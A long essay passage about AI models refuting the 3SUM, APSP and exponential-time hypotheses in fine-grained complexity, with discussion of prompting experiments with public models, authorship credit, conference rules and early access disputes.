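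So a fast algorithm for collinear points would solve 3SUM. But a fast algorithm for 3SUM finds collinear points only on this curve, and points elsewhere in the plane need not correspond to any list of numbers. The best known algorithm for the general problem still takes about n² steps, without even a logarithmic saving. *On a unit ball placement problem* (2026) observes that the 3SUM conjecture is no longer evidence that the exponent must be 2.

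Some evidence of hardness remains. Jeff Erickson and Raimund Seidel proved that an algorithm needs on the order of n² tests if it can only test which side of the line through two points a third point lies on. This is weak support, because 3SUM also had an n² lower bound for a restricted kind of algorithm, and that bound doesn't apply to the new algorithms.

Many lower bounds for dynamic graph problems have lost their support, like the one for collinear points, because their proofs start from 3SUM or APSP. Lower bounds that start from the Online Matrix–Vector problem keep their support. *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (2026) uses that problem's conjectured hardness to show that no algorithm can have both fast updates and fast queries for reachability in a graph whose edges exist only at certain times.

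### The problems that the write-up left alone

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also name problems that their method does not speed up. Two months later, part of that list is out of date:

| Problem | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| k-SUM for odd k from 5 upwards | Faster |
| k-SUM for even k from 4 upwards | No truly faster algorithm |
| 3SUM-Indexing | A new data structure |
| Online Matrix–Vector without hints | No truly subcubic algorithm |
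| SAT with clauses of bounded length | Much faster |
| SAT with clauses of any length | Open in general |
| Orthogonal Vectors | No truly subquadratic algorithm |

The k-SUM problem is to find k numbers that sum to zero among n given numbers. The usual method takes about n^⌈k/2⌉ steps, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. Chan and colleagues improved on this for every odd k by extending their 3SUM method, which avoids matrix multiplication. For k = 5, one can add the numbers in pairs, then look for two pair sums and a single number that sum to zero. This is 3SUM with two lists of n² numbers and one of n, which the usual method solves in n³ steps.

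With k = 4, two lists of pair sums use up all four numbers, leaving no third list. No truly faster algorithm for 4-SUM is known, but there is less evidence that it is hard. The 3SUM hypothesis used to provide such evidence because 3SUM reduces to 4-SUM if one adds a fourth list containing only zero, so the hypothesis implied that 4-SUM takes n² steps.

3SUM-Indexing is the problem of building a data structure that stores n numbers and then decides whether a given number is the sum of two of them. One can store all n² sums, or search the sorted list in about n steps per query. Compromises between these two already existed. A recent one, which *Function Inversion Reporting* (2026) builds on, can answer a query in about n^0.8 steps with n^1.7 memory. Chan and colleagues add one that takes n^1.965 steps to prepare and n^0.965 steps per query.

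Online Matrix–Vector (OMv) has not changed, except for the hinted versions. *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection* (2026) still starts from the OMv conjecture.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The largest correction concerns SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) says that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (where each clause has at most three literals) needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. The strong version, SETH, says that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k at which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed SETH among the conjectures that their work did not affect. Three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses, and Anthropic released its own proof within two days. Cook (2026) reports that a simpler refutation had appeared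 by late November, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

For every fixed k, the algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) steps. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If one ignores the constant, it is still half of n when n is 2^256. Lance Fortnow pointed out on Computational Complexity that the result gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

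The new algorithms only partly cover SAT with clauses of any length. An algorithm can shorten a long clause by splitting into two cases. Either one of its first k literals is true, and the rest of the clause no longer matters, or all k are false, which fixes k variables. If the number of clauses is proportional to n, a large fixed k keeps the number of cases small enough. The write-up states SETH for formulas of this size, so this version of SETH is also false. With n² clauses, k would have to grow faster than log n, and the new algorithms have a guarantee only for fixed k. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) confirm in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the hypothesis for unrestricted clauses is still open.

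The effect on Orthogonal Vectors again depends on the direction of a reduction. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have no 1 in the same position. In 2005 Ryan Williams reduced SAT to this problem by dividing the variables into two halves and writing a vector for every assignment to each half. Each vector has one position per clause, with a 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and a 1 if it does not.

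For the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y", with x in one half and y in the other, setting x to true gives (0, 1) and setting y to false gives (1, 1). Both vectors have a 1 in the second position, so neither choice satisfies the second clause. Setting y to true gives (0, 0), which is orthogonal to (0, 1), so setting both x and y to true satisfies both clauses.

A formula with n variables produces two lists of N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so an algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors with N^(2−ε) steps would solve SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which SETH ruled out. Now that SETH is false, this is no longer a reason to think such an algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors is impossible, but the fast SAT algorithm does not provide one. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique*, states that the conjecture remains open.

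Like collinear points, Orthogonal Vectors has thus lost evidence of hardness without becoming faster to solve, but some evidence remains. The same reduction shows that the problem stays hard for somewhat longer vectors if SAT with unrestricted clauses is hard. Chukhin also proves, without any hypothesis, that fixed-depth circuits need nearly n² gates when the vector length is some power of log n. Many theorists now simply assume the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis. For example, *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) notes that earlier lower bounds for attention in language models were stated under SETH but hold directly under this hypothesis.

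The refutation of SETH also removes an argument in the write-up for treating SAT and 3SUM as different in kind. One can check a suitable proof of either answer to a 3SUM question in about n^1.5 steps, while the best known way to check that a formula has no solution was about as slow as solving it. By a 2016 theorem, if checking must be that slow for SAT, there is no deterministic fine-grained reduction from SAT to 3SUM. That condition fails for formulas with bounded clause length, because a fast algorithm can confirm that they have no solution without being given a proof.

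### Success or loss of foundations

Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their result "a great success for fine-grained complexity". They argue that the hypotheses were meant to be tested, and that the field always focused on the reductions, which remain correct. They add that a reduction is also an algorithm, so one new technique can speed up many problems at once.

The last reason is the strongest. Reductions from old hardness proofs turned an algorithm for thin matrices into faster algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. Without the equivalences, each problem that now has a faster algorithm would have needed its own proof.

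The reductions remain correct, but this is less useful than it sounds. A one-way reduction from 3SUM to collinear points shows that a truly subquadratic algorithm for collinear points would give one for 3SUM. Since 3SUM now has such an algorithm anyway, the implication holds whether collinear points are easy or hard. The reduction still matters for larger savings, because an n^1.5 algorithm for collinear points would give an n^1.5 algorithm for 3SUM. But according to the write-up's abstract, these reductions have so far been used mostly to infer hardness, and they no longer support that inference.

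People had tested the hypotheses as well as relied on them, but the main evidence was that searches for faster algorithms had failed. In hindsight, the failures on dozens of equivalent problems were closer to one failure repeated, because the same technique was missing each time. Gasarch welcomed the good news tentatively on the blog Computational Complexity, writing "Yeah(?)".

Others saw a loss. In his note *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, Nick Fischer of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics describes the old lower bounds as vacuous and mentions colleagues whose planned lectures had disappeared overnight. After ETH was refuted, a *WIRED* headline called decades of research "irrelevant". In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) complained more broadly that applied mathematicians build models to solve a problem and then solve puzzles about the models instead. He thinks complexity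 theory is the best example. The new algorithms have no practical use so far, so they do little to answer his complaint.

Fischer defends a more modest reading, in which a hypothesis marks the limit of current techniques and need not be true, so refuting it is progress. But Fischer also writes in the same note that researchers use hypotheses to decide where not to look, and for 3SUM and APSP that guidance was wrong. The claim of success holds for the equivalences, but the critics are right that the field has lost its evidence of hardness for the one-way reductions and has to find new evidence or a new algorithm for each problem.

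### Replacement hypotheses

Fischer tried to supply new evidence that geometry problems are hard, using the k-AP hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, for k ≥ 4, no algorithm can decide in N^(2−ε) steps whether a set of whole numbers up to N contains k different evenly spaced numbers. The old proofs needed almost no change. In one of them, a long rod has to move from one room to another through small holes in three parallel walls, which it can do only if three holes lie on a line. With k walls instead of three, the holes encode k evenly spaced numbers. This approach restored the lower bounds for nineteen problems, but not for the collinear points problem.

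*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted the hypothesis about a month after the note, using an algorithm that came almost entirely from AI models. The algorithm finds k-cliques in hypergraphs, where an edge joins three or more vertices. One reason to trust the hypothesis had been that methods like Strassen's suit problems that combine three inputs, while this problem combines at least four. The algorithm splits the problem into many parts and, for each part, combines the four inputs in the order that takes the least computation. It also removes some of the remaining evidence that 4-SUM and Orthogonal Vectors are hard.

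Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest a different basis, the balanced form of All-Edges Sparse Triangle. The hypothesis is that it takes m^(4/3−o(1)) steps on a graph with m edges. Its great advantage is that the second halves of many old hardness proofs would work unchanged. The best general algorithm takes about m^1.385 steps with the new bound of 9/4 on ω, which leaves some room for progress. But theorists trusted this problem largely because both 3SUM and APSP reduce to it. That support is gone, and a close relative with one small group of vertices has turned out to be easier than expected. Alman and Vassilevska Williams ask whether this lopsided form can be easier while the balanced form is not.

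They also suggest limiting the old hypotheses to *combinatorial* algorithms, roughly those that avoid the algebra of fast matrix multiplication. Most reductions are combinatorial, so the results linking these problems would still hold. The best combinatorial algorithms for multiplying Boolean matrices still save less than any power of n. But the term has no agreed definition. The 3SUM algorithm of Chan and colleagues uses only hashing and inclusion–exclusion, and they leave readers to decide whether it counts as combinatorial. If it does, the combinatorial 3SUM hypothesis is already false. The combinatorial APSP hypothesis is safer for now, since all known truly subcubic algorithms for APSP multiply matrices.

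Gasarch proposed keeping 3SUM and APSP as hardness assumptions but lowering the exponents, to 1.5 for 3SUM and 2.5 for APSP. These weaker assumptions would survive many further improvements, but n² lower bounds based on 3SUM would fall to n^1.5. His only stated reason for these exponents was his belief that the problems cannot get much easier.

Weakening the hypothesis works better for ETH. Brunner and colleagues use a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, which rules out SAT algorithms with 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Most of the old lower bounds still follow in slightly weaker form. For example, ETH ruled out finding a Hamiltonian cycle (a round trip that visits every vertex once) in a planar graph in 2^o(√n)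 steps, and the older hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)).

That does not bring back the quadratic bounds that came from SETH, such as those for comparing two strings. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new hypothesis about formulas with clauses of logarithmic length to restore them. Its weakness, like that of the others, is that it rests mainly on nobody having refuted it yet.

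### Cryptography based on Zero-k-Clique

The model was originally assigned to work on cryptography that relies on Zero-k-Clique. Cryptographers usually want an attacker to need more than polynomial time. Constructions based on fine-grained problems aim only to make an attacker's running time longer than an honest user's by a factor of some power of n. The security proofs for the Zero-k-Clique constructions assume that solving random instances takes n^(k−o(1)) steps, and that assumption is now known to be false.

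A system can remain secure in practice even if the hardness assumption behind it is false. In an idealised scheme with k = 3 and a million vertices, the honest user only has to read the n² weights, while the attacker has to find a zero-weight triangle. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attacker used to need a million times as many steps as the user. With the write-up's algorithm the factor is about 977,000, and with the better exponent that Majdoddin found, it is about 927,000. The new algorithms' constants are so large that exhaustive search would still be the faster attack in practice.

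For larger k, the write-up lowers the attacker's exponent from k to no less than about 0.9994k. A designer could therefore assume, say, that the problem takes n^(0.99k) steps and accept a slightly smaller gap between the number of steps the user needs and the number the attacker needs. A security proof still works if it tolerates this loss, but one that uses the full n^k has to be redone. Moving to hypergraphs would not restore the old assumption, because Fischer's algorithm also finds zero-weight cliques there faster than exhaustive search once k is more than twice the number of vertices in an edge.

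## Whether the internal model was needed

A week after the write-up appeared, Vassilevska Williams argued that the unreleased model was not needed to refute the two hypotheses, because she and her colleagues could have quickly found the faster algorithms for Exact Triangle, 3SUM and APSP without it. She estimated that they were about one "Claude-hour" away, meaning an hour of work by a version of Claude that was already public. She based this on her own earlier attempts and on an experiment with two public models.

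### An approach that kept failing

In 2019, van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak proposed the hinted matrix–vector conjectures, which the write-up's data structure refutes for thin matrices. Vassilevska Williams was convinced that the conjectures were false and described a simple plan for refuting them to many of her students. She says the model later carried out the same plan, which was to run a recursive matrix multiplication but do only the work needed to compute the requested entries.

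She tried it on the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, but it did not work. In 2022 and 2023 her doctoral student Shyan Akmal tried a few more tensors, also without success. Akmal wrote up these attempts, and the notes lay untouched from March 2023.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention part of this history in a footnote to the write-up, where they say they had tried similar approaches before. But Akmal's notes were private, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the eventual proof they contained.

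The Coppersmith–Winograd tensors were a natural place to start, because at the time they gave the best results for ordinary matrix multiplication. Schönhage's older identity, which turned out to work, handles a narrower range of thin products, and its advantage matters only if you want to skip most of the entries. An expert who ranked the known identities by their usual merits would have tried Schönhage's late.

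### Three prompts to two public models

For the experiment, Vassilevska Williams used Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. She told them not to use the internet, and she switched off their access to her other chats because she had been using Claude while she worked on the write-up.

She gave each model three prompts in turn:

1. She attached Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's 1982 paper and the 2019 paper with the hinted conjectures. She told the model to use the approach in the notes, together with one of the two tensors in Coppersmith's paper, to refute the conjectures.
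2. She described a graph with two outer parts of n vertices, a middle part of n^τ vertices, and at most about n^(2−τ/2) edges between the outer parts. She asked whether the same approach could decide which of those edges lie in a triangle, in truly subquadratic time, for some small τ.
3. She attached Chan and Xu's 2024 paper on reductions from Exact Triangle and told the model that they also work for the lopsided problem. She asked whether it could now conclude that Exact Triangle has a truly subcubic algorithm, which would refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses.

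By her account, both models succeeded every time:

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refute the hinted conjectures | 19 min 44 s | 27 min 1 s |
| Solve the lopsided triangle problem | 30 min 44 s | About 45 min |
| Draw the conclusion for 3SUM and APSP | About 10 min | About 10 min |

The first two prompts took Fable 5.1 about 50 minutes and Opus 5.5 about 72. Vassilevska Williams considers the third prompt unnecessary, because specialists already knew that a fast algorithm for this triangle problem would also give fast algorithms for Exact Triangle, 3SUM and APSP. They had known this for 3SUM since Pătrașcu's 2010 paper. Both models expressed doubt about their final answer because the result seemed too dramatic to be true.

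The second prompt was a nontrivial step, because refuting the hinted conjectures does not automatically refute the 3SUM hypothesis. Let D be the inner dimension n^τ. The simplest of the conjectures implies that once the hint has been processed in less than n² time, each requested entry takes about D steps on average. A method that took D^0.75 steps per entry would refute this conjecture. But the triangle problem requires about n²/√D entries, and computing them at D^0.75 steps each would take n²·D^0.25 steps, which is more than n². A method helps with 3SUM only if it takes fewer than √D steps per entry.

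### The same task without the notes

Vassilevska Williams also tested whether Akmal's notes had made a difference. She gave both models the first task again with only Coppersmith's paper and the conjectures paper, and again told them to use one of the two tensors. Each model tried three times, and all six attempts failed. In one attempt, Fable 5.1 reported a long search and concluded that this approach probably wouldn't work. That was wrong, since the write-up's refutation uses one of those two tensors.

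These failures make it less likely that the models had already learned the new proof in training or from an earlier chat. If they had, they should have been able to produce it without the notes.

Eight runs are very few, but they give moderate evidence that the notes helped. Each model succeeded in its only run with the notes and failed in its three runs without them. If the notes had made no difference, each model's single success would have been equally likely to come in any of its four runs. The chance of it coming in the run with the notes would then have been 1 in 4 for one model and 1 in 16 for both.

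The runs are much weaker evidence of how reliably the prompts work, because a model that solves the task only half the time still has an even chance of solving it on the first try. Vassilevska Williams has no doubt that further runs with the notes would succeed repeatedly, but nobody appears to have published any.

Six failures also do not prove that public models need the notes. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, all six would fail about 53 per cent of the time, but a company that made a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

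Anthropic's internal model also used more computation, producing 16 million output tokens in the session that led to the algorithm. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a half-hour run produces 180,000, about a ninetieth as many. The experiment did not test whether a public model could have found the approach by itself with the same token budget as the internal one.

### What the prompts gave away

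Vassilevska Williams knew the answer when she wrote the prompts. She chose three documents that together contained what the models needed, and she told the models to refute the conjectures. A researcher in 2023 could only have asked whether a refutation was possible. This difference matters because a model can stop too early on such a problem, and someone who did not know the answer might have read Fable 5.1's pessimistic report and given up.

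The prompt also narrowed the choice of tensor to two. This is the most important hint, because in March 2023 Akmal and Vassilevska Williams already had the approach but lacked a tensor that worked with it. In her comparison runs, she removed the notes and kept Coppersmith's paper. She did not report a test with the notes but without that paper, which would have been closer to their position in March 2023.

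The first prompt still left the models a good deal to work out. They had to find that the method works only when the hint is thin, choose between the two tensors, and show that the wanted entries need few multiplications. Akmal's notes can't have contained this last calculation for a tensor that Akmal had not tried.

Vassilevska Williams replies that the prompts contained only the notes and a paper that she and Akmal already knew, and that earlier work on APSP had used this paper. That is true, but the paper contains two algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that the earlier APSP record used the first and the new proof builds on the second.

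This distinction weakens her reply only a little. Vassilevska Williams co-wrote a 2024 paper on thin matrix products that developed the second algorithm further. Majdoddin has since made the identity behind the first algorithm work too, but only with an additional trick. The hinted conjectures are about products of this shape, so Coppersmith's paper was an obvious place to look. Vassilevska Williams thinks anyone who had kept trying tensors would inevitably have reached that paper and found a proof without AI.

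However, a researcher can know a paper without recognizing it as the one that will work. Majdoddin also found that most other identities in the class he examined give no saving, so a researcher who tried them one by one could have failed many more times first. In the three and a half years after Akmal finished the notes, neither Akmal nor Vassilevska Williams tried the tensors in Coppersmith's paper.

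### Whether anyone would have asked

Public models could probably have produced the result if someone had given them the right materials, but it is less clear whether anyone would have.

Most theorists had little reason to look for faster algorithms, because they believed none existed. Gasarch called the 3SUM conjecture "widely believed" in a draft from about 2024 that he later published on Computational Complexity. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers had come to regard the sparse triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field.

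Vassilevska Williams taught the connection between these problems as a reason to think they are hard. Her notes for an October 2024 MIT lecture, *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle*, state the goal of showing that Exact Triangle and listing triangles in sparse graphs are hard under both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Her second and third prompts follow the same chain of reductions to get an algorithm. By the time of the lecture, she had believed for about five years that the hinted conjectures were false. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, a 2026 paper she co-wrote with Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and others, still describes the 3SUM hypothesis as central to fine-grained complexity.

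But her first prompt was about the hinted conjectures, which she had long believed to be false, so it did not require any doubt about 3SUM. If a model had refuted them for her, she would have been well placed to ask the second question, because she taught the reductions that make it important. This is the best argument for her claim.

The missing step was the decision to give the old notes to a model. Neither she nor Akmal had been using language models for research. She began only after seeing a June 2026 paper in which several colleagues, including her former student Yinzhan Xu, explained a proof they had obtained with ChatGPT. She had therefore been using the models for a few months at most when Anthropic contacted her in September. The "Claude-hour" measures the models' working time once someone has written the right prompts, and doesn't count the years that might have passed before anyone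 wrote them.

She also believes that other people were close, perhaps one or two such hours away, but she does not name anyone who had the same approach. The speed of the follow-up work is weak evidence for this. Karingula and Lovett, who also used AI, had their simplified proof within two weeks of the write-up, but they started from a finished proof. Chan and colleagues tried their approach to 3SUM seriously only because the write-up had appeared. Experts had believed for decades that no faster algorithm existed, so knowing that one did was a large hint.

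The gap between internal and public models may also matter less over time. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, expects the ability to solve open mathematical problems to spread quickly to anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription. The experiment partly fits this prediction, since two subscription models completed the proof once someone had shown them the approach.

### What the internal model took from the field

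Vassilevska Williams also claims that Claude could find the algorithm only because of the research community's work and intuitions. This is hard to dispute as far as published work is concerned. The proof builds on decades of published identities and reductions, and even the session's starting point in cryptography came from papers that she and Alman helped write.

Her plan for refuting the hinted conjectures existed in private notes and in conversations with students. Nothing suggests that the internal model had access to either, and it received no human input after its original task. It could have drawn on published work on related ideas, such as the 2025 paper by Alman and Li on evaluating only part of a large recursive computation. The model's proof omitted many citations, so readers cannot tell which of these works it used.

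If the internal model had not seen the notes, her own experiment is evidence of how much the model contributed. The public models had the right paper, a clear target and an instruction to refute it, but they did not find the approach in six attempts without Akmal's notes. The internal model had none of this help and was working on a cryptographic problem, yet it arrived at the approach the notes describe.

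This comparison is uneven because the internal model produced far more text and Anthropic has not disclosed how many similar sessions failed. A fairer test would give a public model the original cryptography assignment and up to 16 million tokens, without the notes or Coppersmith's paper. If the public model found the algorithm, the result would support Vassilevska Williams's claim much better than her prompts do.

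## Who gets credit, and who gets to see such a proof first

The dispute over the notes and the prompts is about who discovered the algorithm. Theorists also disagree about who should count as the author of a proof that a model found, and how much credit the explanation and the older ideas deserve. When people prove a theorem themselves, the same few people usually find the proof, write it up and answer for its mistakes. Here the roles are divided:

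| Role | Who filled it |
|---|---|
| Discovering the main algorithm | Claude |
| Discovering the extensions | Alman and Vassilevska Williams, assisted by Claude |
| Authorship | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| Responsibility for correctness | Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for the whole paper |
| Exposition | Alman and Vassilevska Williams, assisted by Claude |
| Older ideas | Schönhage, Coppersmith, Pătrașcu and many others |

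Alman and Vassilevska Williams say in the paper's abstract that Claude discovered the algorithms. But a citation includes only their names, so anyone who later cites them for the first truly subquadratic 3SUM algorithm will seem to credit them with finding it. Gasarch avoided this on Computational Complexity by crediting the algorithms to Anthropic, though this names the company instead of the model.

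The Anthropic employee who started the session has a weak claim to the discovery. Vassilevska Williams asks whether someone who only tells a model to solve a problem deserves credit for the solution. The employee had not even asked for a faster 3SUM algorithm, since the task was about cryptography.

### Credit shared across the field

Vassilevska Williams reasons that a model draws on everyone's ideas at once without retaining their sources. Readers of a paper can hardly tell whether an idea came from the authors, from a model, or from someone whose work the model draws on. Even the authors can be misled, because a model's output may include unattributed hints from other people's research. She concludes that the whole field now shares the credit for discoveries. Readers can still see whether a paper brings new understanding, so the credit left to an author is for communicating well.

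The missing citations in the model's proof support her point about forgetting. But the two authors restored many of them within five weeks, crediting particular people, such as Schönhage for his identity. This is a reason to credit those people rather than everyone, even if nobody can tell which of their papers the model used.

Human researchers also build on other people's work. Theorists still call the 1982 algorithm Coppersmith's, though it depends on Schönhage's identity. If using earlier ideas were enough to spread the credit across the field, human discoveries would belong to the field too. A model's poor recall of its sources makes attribution harder, but the new step in a proof is still new.

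Shyan Akmal did not find the proof, but he came much closer than most of the field. The write-up's footnote on the earlier attempts attributes them only to "the authors". If everyone shared the credit equally, Akmal would get no more than a theorist who had never thought about the problem.

Her claim about readers is right for papers that don't mention their use of AI. But the write-up describes who did what, so its readers know much more than she suggests, although they have to trust the description. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announces ten AI-generated results, and the company also released a model's narration of its thinking for each solution. These narrations could help historians of a proof, but they are still the model's own account.

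The last step, from discovery to communication, has a different weakness, which is that models can write explanations too. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes how Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of an OpenAI proof of the unique games conjecture, another well-known assumption about which problems are hard, and got one. Claude also helped Alman and Vassilevska Williams with the writing. If authors lose credit for a discovery because readers can't tell who made it, they should lose credit for exposition for the same reason.

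She also undervalues what she and Alman did. The deterministic algorithm and the data structure are new theorems, and they would deserve credit as discoveries even if nobody had explained them well.

The argument is much stronger as advice about what to reward. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten of its solutions would cost about $2,000 in tokens at the prices of its public model Sol. If finding proofs becomes that cheap, people who understand them will be scarcer than proofs, and a field has good reason to reward the scarcer contribution. But this is a reason to give more credit for explanation, and it doesn't help decide who found a particular proof.

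### What the conferences require

Theoretical computer scientists publish their most important results at two annual conferences, STOC and FOCS. A week after posting the write-up, Vassilevska Williams was reluctant to submit it to STOC, although she expected most submissions to contain AI-generated results. She wrote that the community was so divided about credit that she had begun to question whether it needed STOC as a place to publish.

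STOC's rules would have allowed the write-up to be submitted to its 2027 meeting. According to the call for papers, all listed authors must be human and are responsible for the contents. They may use language models but must disclose any substantive use. The write-up has two human authors and a detailed statement about Claude's part in it. The submission deadline was 2 November, four weeks after the write-up appeared.

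FOCS's *Overview and Call for Papers* for 2026 has nearly the same rules. Only people can be authors, and a statement at the end of the paper must identify the AI tool and the parts it materially affected. The deadline was 1 April, months before Anthropic shared the algorithm. ITCS, a smaller theory conference, follows the same policy. The preprint server arXiv, where the write-up appeared, announced in January 2023 that authors must report significant use of generative AI tools, must not list such a tool as an author, and are responsible for everything in the paper, however they produced it.

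A paper whose central algorithm came from a model could easily have failed an older rule of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which sponsors STOC. The rule's wording, which Asiacrypt's *Policy on use of AI tools by authors* reproduces, required a work to represent the authors' own intellectual contributions and not to be "primarily the result of the tool's generative capabilities". The ACM has since updated its policy. The passage quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* sets expectations for responsible use instead of asking authors to disclose every use.

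STOC now tests whether authors understand their papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organizers worry about speakers who present AI-generated proofs and cannot answer basic questions about them. Each submission therefore needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The call for papers also gives substantial weight to clear writing, and the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review.

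These rules partly fit Vassilevska Williams's view that understanding is what authors can still contribute. But the organizers do not say in their explanation how much credit a committee should give for a theorem that its authors understand but did not discover. Committee members could admire the exposition and still disagree about whether the write-up belongs among the year's best research.

The committee also has many more papers to review than before. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, even with a limit of five submissions per author. The public list of submissions contains 1,665 papers.

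### A company as the author

The mathematics site Hexagon lists Anthropic as the only author of *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes the exponential-time hypothesis. The abstract credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. Hexagon labels the text as primarily AI-generated and describes the level of human understanding as "some parts".

This author list solves the citation problem, because nobody who cites the paper will mistake an academic for the discoverer. Readers can also tell from it that no person has claimed to understand the whole proof. But a company cannot explain a lemma to an audience, and STOC would not accept the paper with this author list. The paper's 92 references do at least show that a paper without academic authors can still credit earlier work.

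OpenAI similarly separates responsibility from credit in its announcement of the ten results. It takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and Lean proofs, which its staff helped to prepare, but credits the mathematical arguments to its system. The company says that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that crediting people with an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent both the system's contribution and real human intellectual work.

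The 3SUM paper's byline is accurate if an author is someone who wrote the paper, understands it and will answer for it, which is the definition the conferences use. If an author has to be the person who had the central idea, the byline is misleading and the abstract has to correct it. OpenAI objects to human authorship of proofs that come *entirely* from a model, but this paper contains theorems that its authors derived themselves.

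When people have reworked an AI's proof into a paper, it would be better to list them as its authors and name the discoverer somewhere that later citations will repeat, such as the theorem's title or the bibliographic entry. This would credit both the model and the people who made its proof usable, which naming only the company or only the writers does not.

### Early access for two experts

Vassilevska Williams says that some theorists, whom she does not name, were sad or angry that Anthropic had contacted her and Alman about the proof and not others. She replies that the work required expertise in both fine-grained complexity and matrix multiplication, and that she and Alman were among the people who had both. She says someone else might have done better, and she wants more people to write their own expositions of this result and any other that a model produces.

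Her reply is convincing about the two authors' qualifications, since few people had worked as much on both subjects. But the complaint is also about a company deciding privately which researchers learn first that their field's central assumptions are false. The authors' statement does not explain how Anthropic chose them or whether it considered anyone else.

During those weeks under the confidentiality agreement, the two authors used their early access to find the data structure and refute three more conjectures with it. Other specialists might have found the same results if they had seen the proof in September. Karingula and Lovett's simplified proof shows how quickly outsiders could contribute once they had something to read. While the proof was confidential, other researchers kept using the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses to decide which algorithms were worth looking for.

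In return, the field got a readable paper that laid out the consequences. The day after it appeared, OpenAI gave everyone equal access to a much larger collection. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts, which solve 372 major open problems. Fortnow had Claude build a web page to help theorists navigate the results in their own field. Equal access is worth less when few people can understand the papers, and Gasarch complained that most or all of them were hard to read, even for experts. He predicted that people would need time to produce enlightening versions.

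OpenAI publicly released the proof concerning the exponential-time hypothesis, then arranged for Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study it. Impagliazzo and Paturi had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. According to Novaknown, which cites the magazine *Science*, the three signed no confidentiality agreement and took no payment.

Two days after the announcement, Fortnow recommended Ryan O'Donnell's exposition on the blog Computational Complexity as the best place to start. O'Donnell had no head start, yet he produced a readable proof almost at once, which weakens the case for private access. His exposition does not show that someone could have worked out the effects on dozens of other problems as quickly, and those effects took up much of the 3SUM paper. But a company could publish the proof and pay experts to prepare that longer account while others work at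 the same time.

Secrecy is easier to defend when a result could help an attacker. The new 3SUM algorithm is too slow in practice to threaten anyone's encryption, so there is little security reason to keep it private for a month. Results may also leak even when there is a reason for secrecy. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that before those findings were released, employees made vague posts and researchers claimed to have seen the findings.

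### The Buckmaster dispute

In September 2026, a rumour of this kind contributed to a dispute between OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster had been working with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, on whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time (*blowup*). They describe the project as a personal collaboration without any agreement with Anthropic or the university. They used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

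On 15 August they obtained a proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They checked the proof in Lean a week later and began rewriting it to be readable. The Navier–Stokes equations add friction, and whether their solutions can blow up is one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

By early September, people were saying that Anthropic had solved a major problem. On 3 September, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the work was personal and would soon appear. Three days later, by his account, OpenAI told him that an internal model had proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen the same route to the prize problem.

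Buckmaster says OpenAI at first said the model had simply received the problem statement. During the calls, he learned that a team had worked on the problem, given the model easier problems first, and used an enormous amount of computation. He also says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent the first prompt only after hearing about his and Alpöge's progress.

He asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where they kept their drafts. OpenAI's representatives told him the model did not look up user data, but he says they did not answer the question about training.

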